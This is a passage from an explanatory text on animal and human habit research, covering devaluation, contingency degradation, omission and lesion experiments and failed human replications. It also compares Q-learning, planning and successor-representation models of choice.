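The schedule on which a lever delivers food matters, as well as how much food it has delivered. On a ratio schedule, food comes after a certain number of presses. On an interval schedule, it comes for the first press after a certain time has passed. Suppose a rat speeds up from 10 to 20 presses a minute. If every tenth press delivers a pellet, the rat gets two pellets a minute instead of one. If a pellet becomes available once a minute, it still gets about one.

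Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams compared ratio and interval schedules in 1983. After initial training in which every press produced food, each rat had two sessions on one of the schedules and received 30 pellets in each session. The experimenters then gave half the rats an aversion to the food. In extinction, the aversion reduced pressing in rats trained on the ratio schedule but not in those trained on the interval schedule, so a small amount of interval training was enough to make pressing insensitive to the change in the food's value. This helps explain why Adams's first rats, trained mostly on an interval schedule, had failed to adjust after five days.

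Interval schedules may also make each press less likely to earn a pellet, or leave longer gaps between pellets. Nelson describes how the experimenters used two further groups to check whether these differences mattered. One worked on a ratio schedule where each press was as likely to earn a pellet as on the original interval schedule. The other worked on an interval schedule with the same gaps between pellets as the original ratio schedule. The rats on ratio schedules still adjusted, and the rats on interval schedules still did not.

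This is good evidence for Dickinson's view that habits form when rats stop experiencing a connection between pressing and food. Nelson's own experiments suggest refining that view. Habits appeared as rats settled into a steady rate of pressing. If Nelson then changed the schedule or the size of the reward enough to disrupt this steady pressing, the rats were sensitive to the food's value despite their long training. They also stayed sensitive when pressing and reward had no consistent relation. Nelson concludes that habits form once that relation becomes predictable. On this view, a weak connection produces habits if it is steady, and frequent surprises prevent them, as in the model of Daw and colleagues.

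### Rats that kept adjusting

Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla got different results. In a 1985 experiment, their rats learned two actions for the same food, one with moderate training and one with extensive training. The rats also learned to poke their noses into a hole for a second food. The experimenters then paired one of the foods with illness, and extra training made no difference to how much the rats adjusted their behavior. In their 1988 study, well-trained actions were more sensitive to devaluation of the food than moderately trained ones.

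Dickinson and his colleagues replied that a rat with several actions and foods keeps experiencing the connection between its actions and the food they produce. That is plausible, since each time such a rat switches to another action, the food from the first one stops. In Daw and colleagues' simulation, the reason is instead that the rat has to divide its experience among its actions. Either way, the usual habit experiment, with one lever and one food, is a special case, because a rat outside the laboratory nearly always has something else it could do.

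Eder and Dignath write that many devaluation studies have found no habit even after extensive training. They conclude that long training, a single action and interval schedules all make habits more likely, but that none of these guarantees one, and that researchers still do not understand the necessary conditions well.

They also warn against treating leftover pressing as a sign of habit. Colwill and Rescorla's rats often kept pressing a little for the food that had been made unpleasant. A rat in extinction may press a few more times to find out whether the lever still works. The aversion may also be weaker than it looks, because a rat can start refusing the food before the aversion is complete, and the experimenter can then no longer pair the food with illness. The warning is fair for a rat that presses a little, but it matters less when comparing short and long training, unless long training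 also weakens the aversion, which the results with free pellets leave open.

### Damaging one kind of control

Experiments on the brain provide separate evidence for two kinds of control. Nelson describes a 2003 study by Killcross and Coutureau on two neighbouring regions at the front of the rat's brain, the prelimbic cortex and the infralimbic cortex below it. Each rat earned about 500 rewards by pressing a lever in one chamber, and 50 rewards of a different food by pressing a lever in another chamber. Before each test, the rats could eat as much of one food as they wanted for an hour, which made it temporarily less attractive.

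Rats without brain damage pressed less for the food they had just eaten if they had earned it only 50 times, but not if they had earned it about 500 times. Rats with prelimbic damage did not make this adjustment on either lever, while rats with infralimbic damage made it on both. A duller memory or appetite could explain the effect of prelimbic damage, but it could hardly explain the effect of infralimbic damage, because it would not make well-trained rats more responsive to the food's value.

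The results from the undamaged rats are also relevant to the dispute with Colwill and Rescorla. These rats learned two actions for two foods, and their pressing on the well-trained lever still became insensitive to whether the food was unpleasant. However, they worked at only one lever in each session, so they could not switch between them.

In a follow-up, Coutureau and Killcross trained rats until their pressing was habitual, then switched off the infralimbic cortex with a drug. The rats began to adjust their pressing to the food's value again, so they must have retained their knowledge of what pressing produced despite the long training.

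Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, found a similar division in the striatum, deeper in the brain. They trained rats on interval schedules, which tend to produce habits, and then gave some of them an aversion to the sucrose. Undamaged rats kept pressing in extinction, as did rats with damage to the inner part of the upper striatum. Rats with damage to the outer part, the dorsolateral striatum, pressed less. Their aversion was no stronger than that of the undamaged rats, so the damage had changed how they used it. Faure, Haberland and colleagues (2005), in *Lesion to the Nigrostriatal Dopamine System Disrupts Stimulus-Response Habit Formation*, reported that damage to the striatum's dopamine supply also interferes with habits.

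*Hierarchical Action Control* urges caution in interpreting lesions that make rats stop adjusting when their food becomes unpleasant. A damaged rat may be confused, or unable to combine what it believes about the lever with what it wants, and faulty goal-directed control can look just like a habit. Lesions that make rats start adjusting are harder to attribute to such impairments, but they don't prove that the two kinds of control compete, because habits are fast and removing one may give slower goal-directed planning time to act.

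The same article describes rats with damage to the goal-directed network that kept pressing the lever even when it delivered food they would no longer eat. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that habits store values, because a Q-learner in the maze corrects itself as soon as it tastes the cheese. If these rats had only their habits left, those habits responded poorly to bad results, which is closer to the value-free habits of Miller and colleagues. The finding also suggests that intact rats stop so quickly when spoiled food arrives largely because of goal-directed control.

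### Running a sequence as one unit

In *Hierarchical Action Control*, Bernard Balleine and Amir Dezfouli doubt that a well-trained rat's lever press is a separate reflex. They propose that with practice, pressing the lever and going to the food tray become a single unit, much as people recall a phone number whole and struggle to restart it from the middle. The rat selects the unit, then presses without considering what that press will bring.

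In their model the two kinds of control work together. The situation calls up an action and partly prepares it. The action calls up its outcome, and the rat's evaluation of that outcome either releases the action or blocks it. They base this partly on an experiment in which rats learned two actions in strict alternation, with the first action and its food always coming before the second action and its food. The experimenters stopped delivering food until the rats stopped performing both actions, then gave them one free portion of the first food. The rats performed the second action, which had always followed that food, although they should have returned to the first action if they had treated the food as a goal. Making the free food unpleasant did not weaken this effect. In a related experiment, making an action's food unpleasant led rats to perform the action less vigorously but did not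 change which action they selected.

Brain recordings fit the idea that actions are grouped into units. *Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) reviews work on rats and mice that learned to run a T-shaped maze for a reward. Early on, cells in the dorsolateral striatum were active throughout a run. With practice, the activity became concentrated at the beginning and end. This pattern faded when the experimenters removed the rewards or cut them sharply, and it returned almost completely when the rewards did. Rats need this region for habits, and its activity seems to mark the start and end of a sequence, but it doesn't show that the rats had stopped evaluating the steps in between.

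The proposal does not by itself explain why some rats keep pressing after devaluation. If a rat chooses a unit for its outcome, it ought to reject the whole unit once the food becomes unpleasant. The account could add a stored value for the unit that the rat fails to update, but that brings back the problem that units were meant to solve. Drummond and Niv's rats pressed the lever but mostly left the chain alone, so they broke off in the middle of a practised sequence. Adams's rats with free pellets had little chance to practise pressing and going to the tray as a sequence, yet they still failed to adjust. Smith and Graybiel themselves argue that brain circuits can monitor a habit while the animal carries it out, which is hard to reconcile with a unit that runs to the end unchecked.

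Units probably explain some insensitivity, especially in the steps of a longer routine. They are a poor explanation for all of it.

### What changed and what did not

Whatever caused the insensitivity, the rats that adjusted had never received the disliked food for pressing the lever. A change in an outcome's value can therefore change an action without new practice, at least after limited training and under some reward schedules.

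The injections changed only the food. They gave the rats no reason to think the lever had stopped producing pellets, and no group received pellets during the test. Pressing less under these conditions does not prove that a rat understands that pressing causes food to arrive. The lever might merely remind the rat of the pellets and so discourage it from pressing. *Hierarchical Action Control* notes that animals' learned reactions to signals for food also often weaken when the food loses its value. To find out whether a rat's pressing depends on what pressing causes, an experimenter has to change what the lever does and leave the food alone.

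## Rats whose actions stopped having their usual effects

An experimenter can give a rat free food whenever it isn't pressing a lever. Each press still produces food as often as before, but the rat would get just as much by doing nothing. This procedure, called contingency degradation, changes the effect of pressing without making the food any less attractive.

The formula for contingency is:

Contingency = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

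The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a rat has a 1 in 20 chance of a pellet in any second in which it presses, and no chance in any other second. The contingency is 0.05 − 0 = 0.05. A rat that presses in 20 seconds of every minute gets one pellet a minute on average, and a rat that presses in 40 gets two. The experimenter then adds a 1 in 20 chance of a free pellet in every second without a press, and the contingency becomes 0.05 − 0.05 = 0. The rat now gets three pellets a minute on average, however much it presses.

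The table applies the formula to the main procedures, using the same numbers.

| Procedure | Chance of food in a second with a press | Chance of food in a second without a press | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Contingency degradation | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Omission | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

Degradation and extinction both bring the contingency to zero, but reward stops following presses only in extinction. Writers don't always distinguish the two. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) uses the name "contingency degradation" for a simulation in which pressing is rewarded half of the time at first and then never, while the alternative, leisure, keeps its small fixed reward. An agent in that simulation could stop pressing simply because pressing was no longer rewarded.

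In *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, Hammond (1980) set one probability of reward for each second with a lever press and another for each second without, so that rats could not alter the probabilities by pressing faster or slower. All 57 rats started with a high positive contingency between pressing and receiving water, and he then moved them to a lower, zero or negative one. They pressed less when the contingency fell. For the rats moved to zero contingency, a press was as likely to bring water as before, so Hammond concluded that extinction could not explain the decline.

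His result also helps address the concern that the lever in the devaluation experiments may merely remind a rat of its food. When free rewards start, the rat gets more rewards in the presence of the lever, three a minute instead of one in the example above. If the lever worked only as a reminder, the rat should press at least as much as before.

### What else could reduce pressing

Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre (2013), in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, conclude from degradation experiments, as researchers usually do, that an animal that presses less once the food is free must have been learning and constantly updating which action leads to which outcome, and must use that knowledge to choose.

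But a Q-learner would also press less. It stores one value for pressing and another for doing something else. Free food raises the second value until it matches the first, so the Q-learner no longer favors pressing.

Even if lever pressing were a Thorndike-style habit, a rat given free rewards could press less. Each free reward strengthens the link between the chamber and whatever the rat was doing when the reward arrived, such as sniffing at the food tray. The link between the lever and pressing stays as strong as it was, but these other responses now compete with pressing. Repeated trips to the tray to collect free food also leave the rat less time to press.

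In an experiment with one lever and one reward, a decline in pressing when rewards are free is weak evidence of goal-directed control. If pressing doesn't decline, that is somewhat better evidence of a habit, and Miller and colleagues report that their value-free model reproduces this result.

### Two levers and two foods

Adding a second lever and a second food rules out some of these explanations. Halbout, Hutson and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term effects of THC exposure on reward learning and motivated behavior*, used this design to test whether THC, the main psychoactive component of cannabis, has lasting effects on how rats make decisions. They had given THC to half of their 40 rats more than two months before training.

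The rats learned to press one lever for grain pellets and another for sweetened condensed milk. Each lever had its own daily session, and by the end of ten days a reward took 20 presses on average. The degradation phase came after several other tests and also lasted ten days. In any second when a rat pressed the lever, it had a 1 in 20 chance of getting that lever's usual food. In any second when it didn't press, it had a 1 in 20 chance of getting free food. Each rat always got the same free food, whichever lever was in the chamber.

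If a rat's free food was pellets, pressing the pellet lever no longer made pellets more likely, so that lever's contingency was 0. Milk still came only from pressing the milk lever, which had a contingency of 0.05. The free pellets arrived in both levers' sessions, so trips to the tray should have interfered with pressing each lever about equally.

The rats pressed both levers less as the days passed, especially the lever whose food they could get for free. After the sixth and tenth days, the experimenters gave them five minutes with both levers and no food. Overall, the rats preferred the lever whose food still depended on pressing.

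Distraction by free food would explain why the rats pressed both levers less, but so would good planning. If a rat likes pellets and milk equally, then for each second it presses for milk, it gives up an equal chance of a free pellet. Pressing the milk lever therefore gains it nothing, although the contingency between pressing and milk is still positive. The formula covers one outcome at a time, while a planner has to add up everything that an action brings and prevents.

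This makes the preference for the milk lever harder to explain than it looks. If only total reward matters, a rat that likes both foods equally has no reason to prefer that lever, and a Q-learner would store the same value for pressing either one. Rats may be sensitive to the specific link between an action and its food, as well as to the total amount of food they get. Alternatively, they may have grown tired of pellets. A rat that presses in a third of the seconds in two 20-minute sessions gets about 100 pellets a day and only 20 helpings of milk. Free pellets might then reduce pressing by making pellets less attractive, in which case degradation would be a kind of devaluation. The experimenters kept the rats hungry throughout, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. Letting the rats choose between the two foods just before the final test would help show whether they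 had tired of pellets.

### Days to learn, minutes to use

The rats were slow to adjust. Among those given injections without THC, rats injected as adolescents strongly preferred the useful lever at the final test, but rats injected as adults still showed no reliable preference after ten days and about 200 minutes with the degraded lever.

Yet earlier in the experiment, the rats as a group had adjusted to a change in a food's value within five minutes. Halbout and colleagues let them eat as much as they wanted of one food for an hour, then gave them both levers but no food. The rats pressed less on the lever that had earned the food they had just eaten.

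The difference isn't surprising, because a rat can't learn from a meal that pressing has become pointless. It has to spend time not pressing, notice that food arrives anyway, and compare this with what happens when it presses. An ideal observer would learn this quickly, since with a 1 in 20 chance of food each second, the probability of getting nothing in a full minute without pressing is only about 5%. The rats took much longer. They may have been slow to learn, slow to act on what they had learned, or both, and a degradation test measures the two together.

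Rats given THC in adulthood responded to a less valuable food as untreated rats of the same age did, but by the end they showed a clearer preference for the useful lever. Halbout and colleagues interpret this as better learning of the contingency. It would be odd to call these rats more goal-directed in general, since THC changed the result of only one of the two tests.

### When pressing prevents food

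An omission test goes further by making the contingency negative. Food arrives automatically as long as the animal does not press, and each press delays it. An animal that keeps pressing therefore gets less food than it would if it stopped.

Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, gave mice this test after short and long training. The mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink while a ring attached to the skull held their heads still, so that researchers could later record from the same brain cells for weeks. After learning to press, all the mice had one session in which the drink became available about every 15 seconds. The interval then increased to about 30 seconds, and one group trained for two more days and the other for seven.

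In the omission test, a drink arrived every 20 seconds, but every press set the timer back to zero. A mouse that never pressed would get about 180 drinks in the hour, and one that pressed every 15 seconds would get none. The mice with longer training pressed more and received fewer drinks than those with shorter training. They also pressed more in a ten-minute test without drinks the next day. In an earlier test, the mice with shorter training had pressed less for a drink they had just had plenty of, but the mice with longer training had not. When the researchers used a drug-controlled switch to quieten the dorsolateral striatum, a region that rats also need for habits, the mice with longer training became sensitive again both to having had plenty of the drink and to the omission rule.

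The drinking spout was right in front of the mouse, so it could collect a free drink without leaving the lever. The two tests also agreed, which makes it less likely that a quirk of either one produced the result.

However, the omission session lasted an hour, and the mice were getting or missing drinks throughout. Pressing no longer earned a reward, which is enough to weaken a habit of Thorndike's type or lower a Q-learner's stored value. A mouse with a weak habit would give up sooner than a mouse with a strong one, even if neither knew that pressing delayed the drink. The total number of presses shows that the mice with less training pressed less under the new rule, but not that they changed their behaviour as soon as they understood it.

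Researchers can isolate the effect of the omission rule by pairing each rat with a partner that receives food at the same moments, whatever the partner does. Pressing earns nothing for either rat, and both eat equally often. If the rat under the omission rule presses less than its partner, it must be because its own presses hold back food. The comparison still depends on learning, because both rats learn during the session how food is delivered.

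A milder change keeps the old action rewarded and adds a better option. In *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory*, well-trained rats could still press a lever for food, but poking their noses into a hole was now rewarded twice as often. Rats that had received only saline poked more as the session progressed, without significantly reducing their lever pressing. Unlike the Q-learner that got stuck when the doors changed places in the simulated maze, these rats found the better option, though they did so by trying it.

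### Swapping which lever earns which food

After the first devaluation test, Halbout and colleagues swapped the foods, so the lever that had produced milk now produced pellets and the other lever produced milk. The rats trained this way for five days. They then ate their fill of one food and had five minutes with both levers and no food, as before.

The rats pressed less on the lever that now earned the food they had just eaten. A rat still relying on the original pairings would have pressed less on the lever that used to earn that food.

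This is much better evidence about what the rats knew than a simple decline in pressing. Both levers delivered food at the same rate before and after the swap, so a Q-learner that liked both foods equally would store the same value for each lever. A habit would not favour the correct lever either, since the rats had practised both. To choose correctly, a rat had to connect each lever with its current food and combine that with how much it wanted the food. The swap does not rule out that the rat connected the food with the sight of the lever instead of the act of pressing.

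The rats had five days to learn the new arrangement, so the experiment does not show how quickly they learned it. But they used it in the test without practice. No rat had pressed either lever under the new arrangement while full of one of the foods, and the test gave them no food to learn from.

### Mazes where one experience was enough

Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik had come closer to showing immediate adaptation in 1930, in a latent learning experiment that used a maze instead of levers. Hungry rats ran once a day through a maze with 14 junctions. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third first found food on the eleventh day. On the twelfth day, the third group made about as few wrong turns as the rats that had always found food.

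The Q-learner from the simulated maze could not do this. Each rewarded run would carry the food's value back by only one junction, so the value of the correct turn at the first junction would not begin to rise until the fourteenth rewarded run. A method that credits every turn of a successful run would learn faster, but it would also credit the wrong turns. The rats seem to have learned the layout before it brought them any reward, and they needed only one meal to start using it.

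The other experiment blocked the rats' usual route to food. Three paths led from a junction to the food, one short, one medium and one long. The short and medium paths shared the last stretch before the food. The rats learned to take the short path, and to take the medium path if a barrier blocked the short one near the start. Tolman and Honzik then put the barrier on the shared stretch. Most rats ran down the short path, met the barrier, went back to the junction and took the long path.

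The medium path had worked whenever the short one was blocked, so practice favoured it. A Q-learner would lower its value for the short path and take the next best, the medium one. Only a rat that knew where the medium path led could tell that the same barrier blocked that path too. The rats had not tried the medium path since the change, so their first choice after meeting the barrier could not have come from new practice with it.

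The latent learning and detour experiments are therefore the ones in which rats changed their behavior at the first opportunity after the relevant discovery. In the degradation and omission experiments, animals eventually changed their behavior, sometimes sooner after short training than after long training. The food swap falls in between, because the rats learned the new arrangement slowly but used it immediately once their appetites changed.

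A weakness of the detour experiment is that a rat in an open maze might see from the junction that the medium path now runs into a barrier. Avoiding a visible barrier takes much less knowledge than working out that two paths share a stretch.

### What a clean test requires

To test for immediate adaptation, an experimenter must let the animal discover that an action's effects have changed without letting it practise the action under the new conditions. Only the first choice after this discovery counts, because the animal can learn from the result. The outcome must be as attractive as before, unless the experimenter separately and deliberately changes its value. Old habits and stored values must favour a different choice from the one a planner would make, or at least favour neither option.

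An experiment with levers could meet most of these conditions by using a signal. Suppose a rat learns that under a steady light the left lever earns pellets and the right lever milk, and that under a flashing light the foods are swapped. It practises all four combinations equally. The experimenter then lets it eat its fill of pellets, turns on one of the lights and records the first press. A goal-directed rat should press for milk, which means the right lever under the steady light and the left under the flashing one. Habit should not produce this pattern, because the rat has practised every combination equally, and neither should Q-learning, because every combination has been equally rewarded. Since the light signals which arrangement is in force, a rat that learns contingencies slowly would not fail for that reason alone. The test would still reveal little about how a rat responds to a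 change it has never met before, which the detour experiment is better suited to study.

An animal outside the laboratory may have to look for the signal. Miller and colleagues describe a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze where the reward is on the left in one context and on the right in the other, and a coloured cue at the bottom of the maze shows which context applies. An agent that goes straight for a reward misses it half of the time. An agent that keeps track of its own uncertainty goes down to read the cue first and then goes to the correct arm. After about 18 trials in a context that never changed, this agent stopped checking the cue and went directly to the reward. If the reward had then moved to the other side, the agent would have gone to the wrong arm at least once because it was no longer checking the cue.

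## People tested for habits in the laboratory

Adams published his classic result on overtrained rats in 1982. Tricomi, Balleine and O’Doherty reported the first human version in 2009, in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, using a task modelled on the rats' lever-pressing.

Hungry volunteers lay in a brain scanner and pressed buttons for M&Ms and Fritos corn chips. An abstract picture on the screen indicated which food they could earn, and a diagram showed which button to use. They could press as often as they liked. Each second there was a 1 in 10 chance that a reward would become available, and the next press collected it. One group trained for 16 minutes on a single day and the other for 96 minutes over three days. Everyone then ate one of the two foods until it was no longer pleasant and went back into the scanner for a three-minute extinction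 test.

The 16 people with one day of training cut their pressing for the food they were full of much more than for the other food, but the 15 people with three days of training showed no such difference. The two groups had pressed at similar rates before the meal and reported a similar loss of liking for the food they had eaten. As training went on, the pictures produced a growing response in the posterior putamen, which researchers think corresponds to the region that rats need for habits.

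### Five attempts to repeat the effect

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five experiments that tested for the same effect of training and did not find it. In two of them, people pressed foot pedals to prevent either a shock to one wrist or a loud noise in one ear. The experimenters then disconnected one electrode or removed one earpiece, so one of the two pedals no longer served any purpose.

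In another experiment, people learned which key to press for each of four symbols to win pictures of coins. They practised two symbols for three days and the other two for one day. The experimenters then announced a stock market crash that made some coins count against people's scores, and people had to avoid pressing a key when a symbol stood for one of those coins. The remaining two experiments, in New York and Amsterdam, copied Tricomi and colleagues' procedure as closely as possible but without the scanner.

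The last column of the table gives a Bayes factor, which compares two explanations of the data. A value of 4 means the data are four times as likely if training makes no difference to how people adjust as they are if it does. A value below 1 means the data are more likely if training does make a difference.

| What people worked for | People | Shorter and longer training | Bayes factor for no effect of training |
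|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | 1.77 |
| Avoiding noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | 0.71 |
| Coins | 43 | 32 and 160 trials per symbol | 4.04 |
| M&Ms and Fritos | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | 3.96 |
| M&Ms and popcorn | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | 3.71 |

People adjusted well in the avoidance experiments. When an electrode came off, they pressed the pedal that had become useless 74% less and the one that was still useful only 2% less. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of training, but people with 96 trials adjusted at least as well as those with 48, which does not fit a habit that grows with practice.

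In the popcorn experiment, the groups trained for one day and three days had almost identical results. After one day of training, people pressed 0.31 more times a second for the food they still wanted and 1.1 fewer times a second for the other, a difference of 1.41. After three days, the difference was 1.39.

The coin and food experiments provide moderate evidence that training had no effect, while the avoidance experiments are inconclusive. Each food experiment tested more people than Tricomi and colleagues did. However, no one trained for more than three days, and de Wit and colleagues accept that more training might have produced a habit. People also kept pressing somewhat for food they no longer wanted, especially in the two food experiments. Some of that pressing could have been habitual, but it did not increase with training.

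A small difference in procedure might explain the original result. Tricomi and colleagues told people on the first day that they did not have to keep pressing if they wanted no more food. The one-day group heard this on the day of the test, and the three-day group heard it two days before the test. De Wit and colleagues, who repeated the instruction every day, suspect that this difference in procedure is minor. But it means that the original groups differed in how recently they had heard that they could stop, as well as in how much they had practised.

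These results also offer another possible explanation for a finding about obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). In an earlier version of the shock experiment, patients with OCD responded like other people after brief training, but after longer training they pressed more often than others to avoid a shock that could no longer come. This suggested that they formed habits quickly. If practice builds similar habits in everyone and most people can override them, the patients may instead have difficulty with goal-directed control. As support, de Wit and colleagues cite a study of a similar task in which patients' failures to adjust were related to how well they knew which response produced which outcome, but not to how well they knew which response went with which signal.

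### When pressing loses money

*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that changed what an action did instead of what its outcome was worth. In each, students could press a key once a second when a shape was on the screen. During training, pressing had a 60% chance of producing coins and waiting had none, a contingency of 0.6. In the test, pressing still had a 60% chance, but waiting had a 90% chance, so the contingency was −0.3. Over a two-minute block, someone who pressed every second would collect about 72 rewards, and someone who never pressed would collect about 108.

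Each student learned to respond to two shapes over three days and had about four times as much practice with one as with the other. If practice builds habits, students should have found it harder to stop pressing for the shape they had practiced more.

| Experiment | Students | Seconds with a press, less-practised shape | Seconds with a press, well-practised shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 88% in training, 36% in test | 90% in training, 38% in test |
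| 2 | 57 | 88% in training, 63% in test | 92% in training, 62% in test |
| 3 | 147 | 91% in training, 38% in test | 91% in training, 40% in test |

Practice made no detectable difference. The first experiment showed a possible effect in a comparison that used only each student's first test, before anyone had learned that the rules for these two shapes could change. Molinero and colleagues made the third experiment large enough to detect an effect of that size and did not find one.

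Students still pressed in more than a third of the seconds when waiting would have paid better. After each block they rated how far pressing caused or prevented the reward, and those who kept pressing tended to still think it helped. Someone who believes this and wants money has a good reason to press, so Molinero and colleagues classify this pressing as goal-directed but based on a mistaken belief.

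The mistake is easy to make in this task because a student who presses every second never finds out what would happen without pressing, just as the simulated rat that always took the left door never found out that the cheese had moved. In the second experiment, the average rating in the test was about −5 on a scale from −100 to 100, so as a group these students had hardly noticed that pressing now cost them money. Like the omission test in mice, the procedure measures how fast people learn about a change and how readily they act on it, without separating the two.

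Molinero and colleagues also question an earlier study by Vaghi and colleagues, in which patients with OCD kept responding after the contingency fell even though they knew that it had fallen. The patients responded more than other people mainly when the contingency was low but still above zero. If pressing has no penalty and still makes a reward slightly more likely, pressing as often as possible earns the most. Continuing to respond is good evidence of habit only if responding now leaves the person worse off, which is why the test with the two shapes included contingencies below zero.

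### People who still want the food

Two other groups have repeated Tricomi and colleagues' experiment. Pool and colleagues ran it at several sites, and Gera and colleagues ran it in a scanner, in case the stress of being scanned had helped to produce habits in the original. Neither group found an effect of longer training. In both studies, most people kept pressing much as before for the food they had just eaten their fill of, whether they had trained for one day or three. The researchers concluded that the task produces habits so readily that one day is enough, leaving no room for more training to make a difference.

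In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue that these people were pressing for food they still wanted. People in the test know that nobody will make them eat what they win. They may want it for later, think the experimenter wants a high score, or press out of boredom. Some may have stopped eating before they were full, out of embarrassment or to get the session over with. In another experiment, smokers kept responding to signals for tobacco after smoking as much as they wanted, presumably because they knew they would want cigarettes again.

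To make the loss of value harder to miss, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds, each of which added to the player's pay. After training, players read that because of a crisis, one of the two (gold, for example) would now reduce their money. Of the 107 students in the analysis, 55 had trained for one day and 52 for three.

They scored each student's adjustment as the change in pressing for the reward that kept its value minus the change in pressing for the one that lost it. A student who keeps pressing three times a second for diamonds but drops from three to 0.5 for gold scores 0 − (−2.5) = 2.5. A score near zero is supposed to indicate a habit.

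The length of training again made no significant difference to how much students adjusted. A statistical procedure sorted them into two groups by their scores, and 71 of the 107 fell into the group that clearly adjusted. That group included 56% of those with one day of training and 77% of those with three. If one day had produced strong habits, longer training should not have increased the proportion who adjusted. Even the other 36 students mostly pressed less for the reward that now cost them money.

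Students who disliked the devalued reward less also tended to reduce their pressing less, with a correlation of 0.32, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the earlier data on food. They compared how much more people's liking fell for the devalued food than for the other food with how much people adjusted their behaviour, and found correlations of 0.20 in Pool's experiment and 0.28 in Gera's.

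These correlations support the argument, but they are modest and leave most of the variation between people unexplained. Some of that variation may be noise in the ratings. Money also differs from snacks in ways other than how reliably it can lose its value, and the experiment had no comparison group that worked for food. An explicit warning about losing money may itself prompt people to think about what they are doing. The results therefore make it doubtful that the earlier participants had formed habits in a day, but they do not show that all of those participants still wanted the food.

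The score can also be misleading. A student who pressed for gold only once every five seconds in training and then stopped completely would score about 0.2, close to the score of someone who kept pressing at the same rate. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found that the procedure had classed some students in their own data as insensitive even though those students never pressed for the devalued reward in the test.

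Weak devaluation is a less convincing explanation of Tricomi and colleagues' original result. Liking for the food fell by a similar amount in both groups, but only one group pressed less for it. Chance in a small sample or the timing of the instructions would explain that difference better.

### New rewards and new routes

Other experiments compare how well people adjust to different kinds of change, rather than comparing long with short training. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes one such task, which uses short sequences of pictures. Suppose a person learns that picture A leads to B and then to C, which is worth 10 points, and that picture D leads to E and then to F, which is worth 1. Given a choice between A and D, the person should choose A.

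The experimenter then shows participants the later part of each sequence, starting from B or E, with one of two changes. In the reward condition, C now pays 1 and F pays 10. In the transition condition, the payments stay the same, but B now leads to F and E to C. Participants never see A or D during this stage. Finally, they choose between A and D again, and D is the better choice after either change.

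As in the simulated maze, a planner should switch to D in both conditions, and a Q-learner that learns only from direct experience should stay with A in both. An agent with a successor representation should switch when the rewards change but not when the route changes.

In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) found in two experiments that people were more sensitive to changed rewards than to changed transitions. The researchers concluded that people use a successor representation for some of their choices, and that this suggests a subtler idea of habit, in which a person fails to update a prediction about where an action leads.

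This gap counts against a pure Q-learner and against a planner that learns about both changes equally fast, but it does not rule out a planner that updates its map of the routes more slowly. For comparison with human choices, *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulated a planner with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. With those rates, after one exposure to the swapped rewards in the picture task, a planner's estimate for A falls from 10 to 1.9 and its estimate for D rises from 1 to 9.1, so it would choose D. After one exposure to the swapped routes, it assigns only a 30% chance to B leading to F, so A is still worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3 and D only 3.7, and it would choose A. After a second exposure, the estimates are about 5.4 for A and 5.6 for D, and it would choose D.

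A slow planner would eventually adjust to the new routes if it saw them often enough before the choice. An agent that had only a successor representation and never replayed or imagined the whole sequence would not adjust until it had started from A or D again.

### One trial of the two-step task

The spaceship game described earlier is a version of the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. The task has become a popular way to estimate how much a person relies on each kind of learning, because it doesn't require long training or making a food less appealing.

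Suppose ship 1 flies to the red planet on 70% of trips and to the blue planet on the rest, and ship 2 does the reverse. A player thinks each planet has a 0.5 chance of treasure. She picks ship 1, which makes one of its less common trips to the blue planet, and she finds treasure there.

A simple model-free learner credits the ship. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of ship 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.75 while ship 2 stays at 0.5, so it picks ship 1 again. A planner credits the planet. Blue rises to 0.75 and red stays at 0.5, which gives:

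Ship 1 = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

Ship 2 = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

The planner switches to ship 2. Most people's choices mix these two patterns, so researchers have usually inferred that people combine both kinds of learning.

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare challenged this inference in 2020. They showed that a player who only plans, but with a wrong idea of how the game works, can seem to combine planning with model-free learning. For example, a player might take the unusual flight as a sign that ship 1 has changed its route and now usually goes to the blue planet. She would then pick ship 1 again to get back to the treasure, and an analyst would count that choice as model-free. Feher da Silva and Hare found evidence that many players misunderstand the game in important ways. When they gave people more detailed instructions, people chose mostly as a planner would, with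 little or no sign of simple model-free learning.

Even when players understand this game, their model-free choices may not measure habit. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies that gave people both the two-step task and a devaluation test. People who planned more in the game adjusted better when an outcome lost its value, as they should if both tests measure goal-directed control. But people whose choices were more model-free adjusted neither better nor worse. This counts against equating model-free learning with habit, and it fits the view of Miller and colleagues that habits do not store values at all.

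### Half a second to respond

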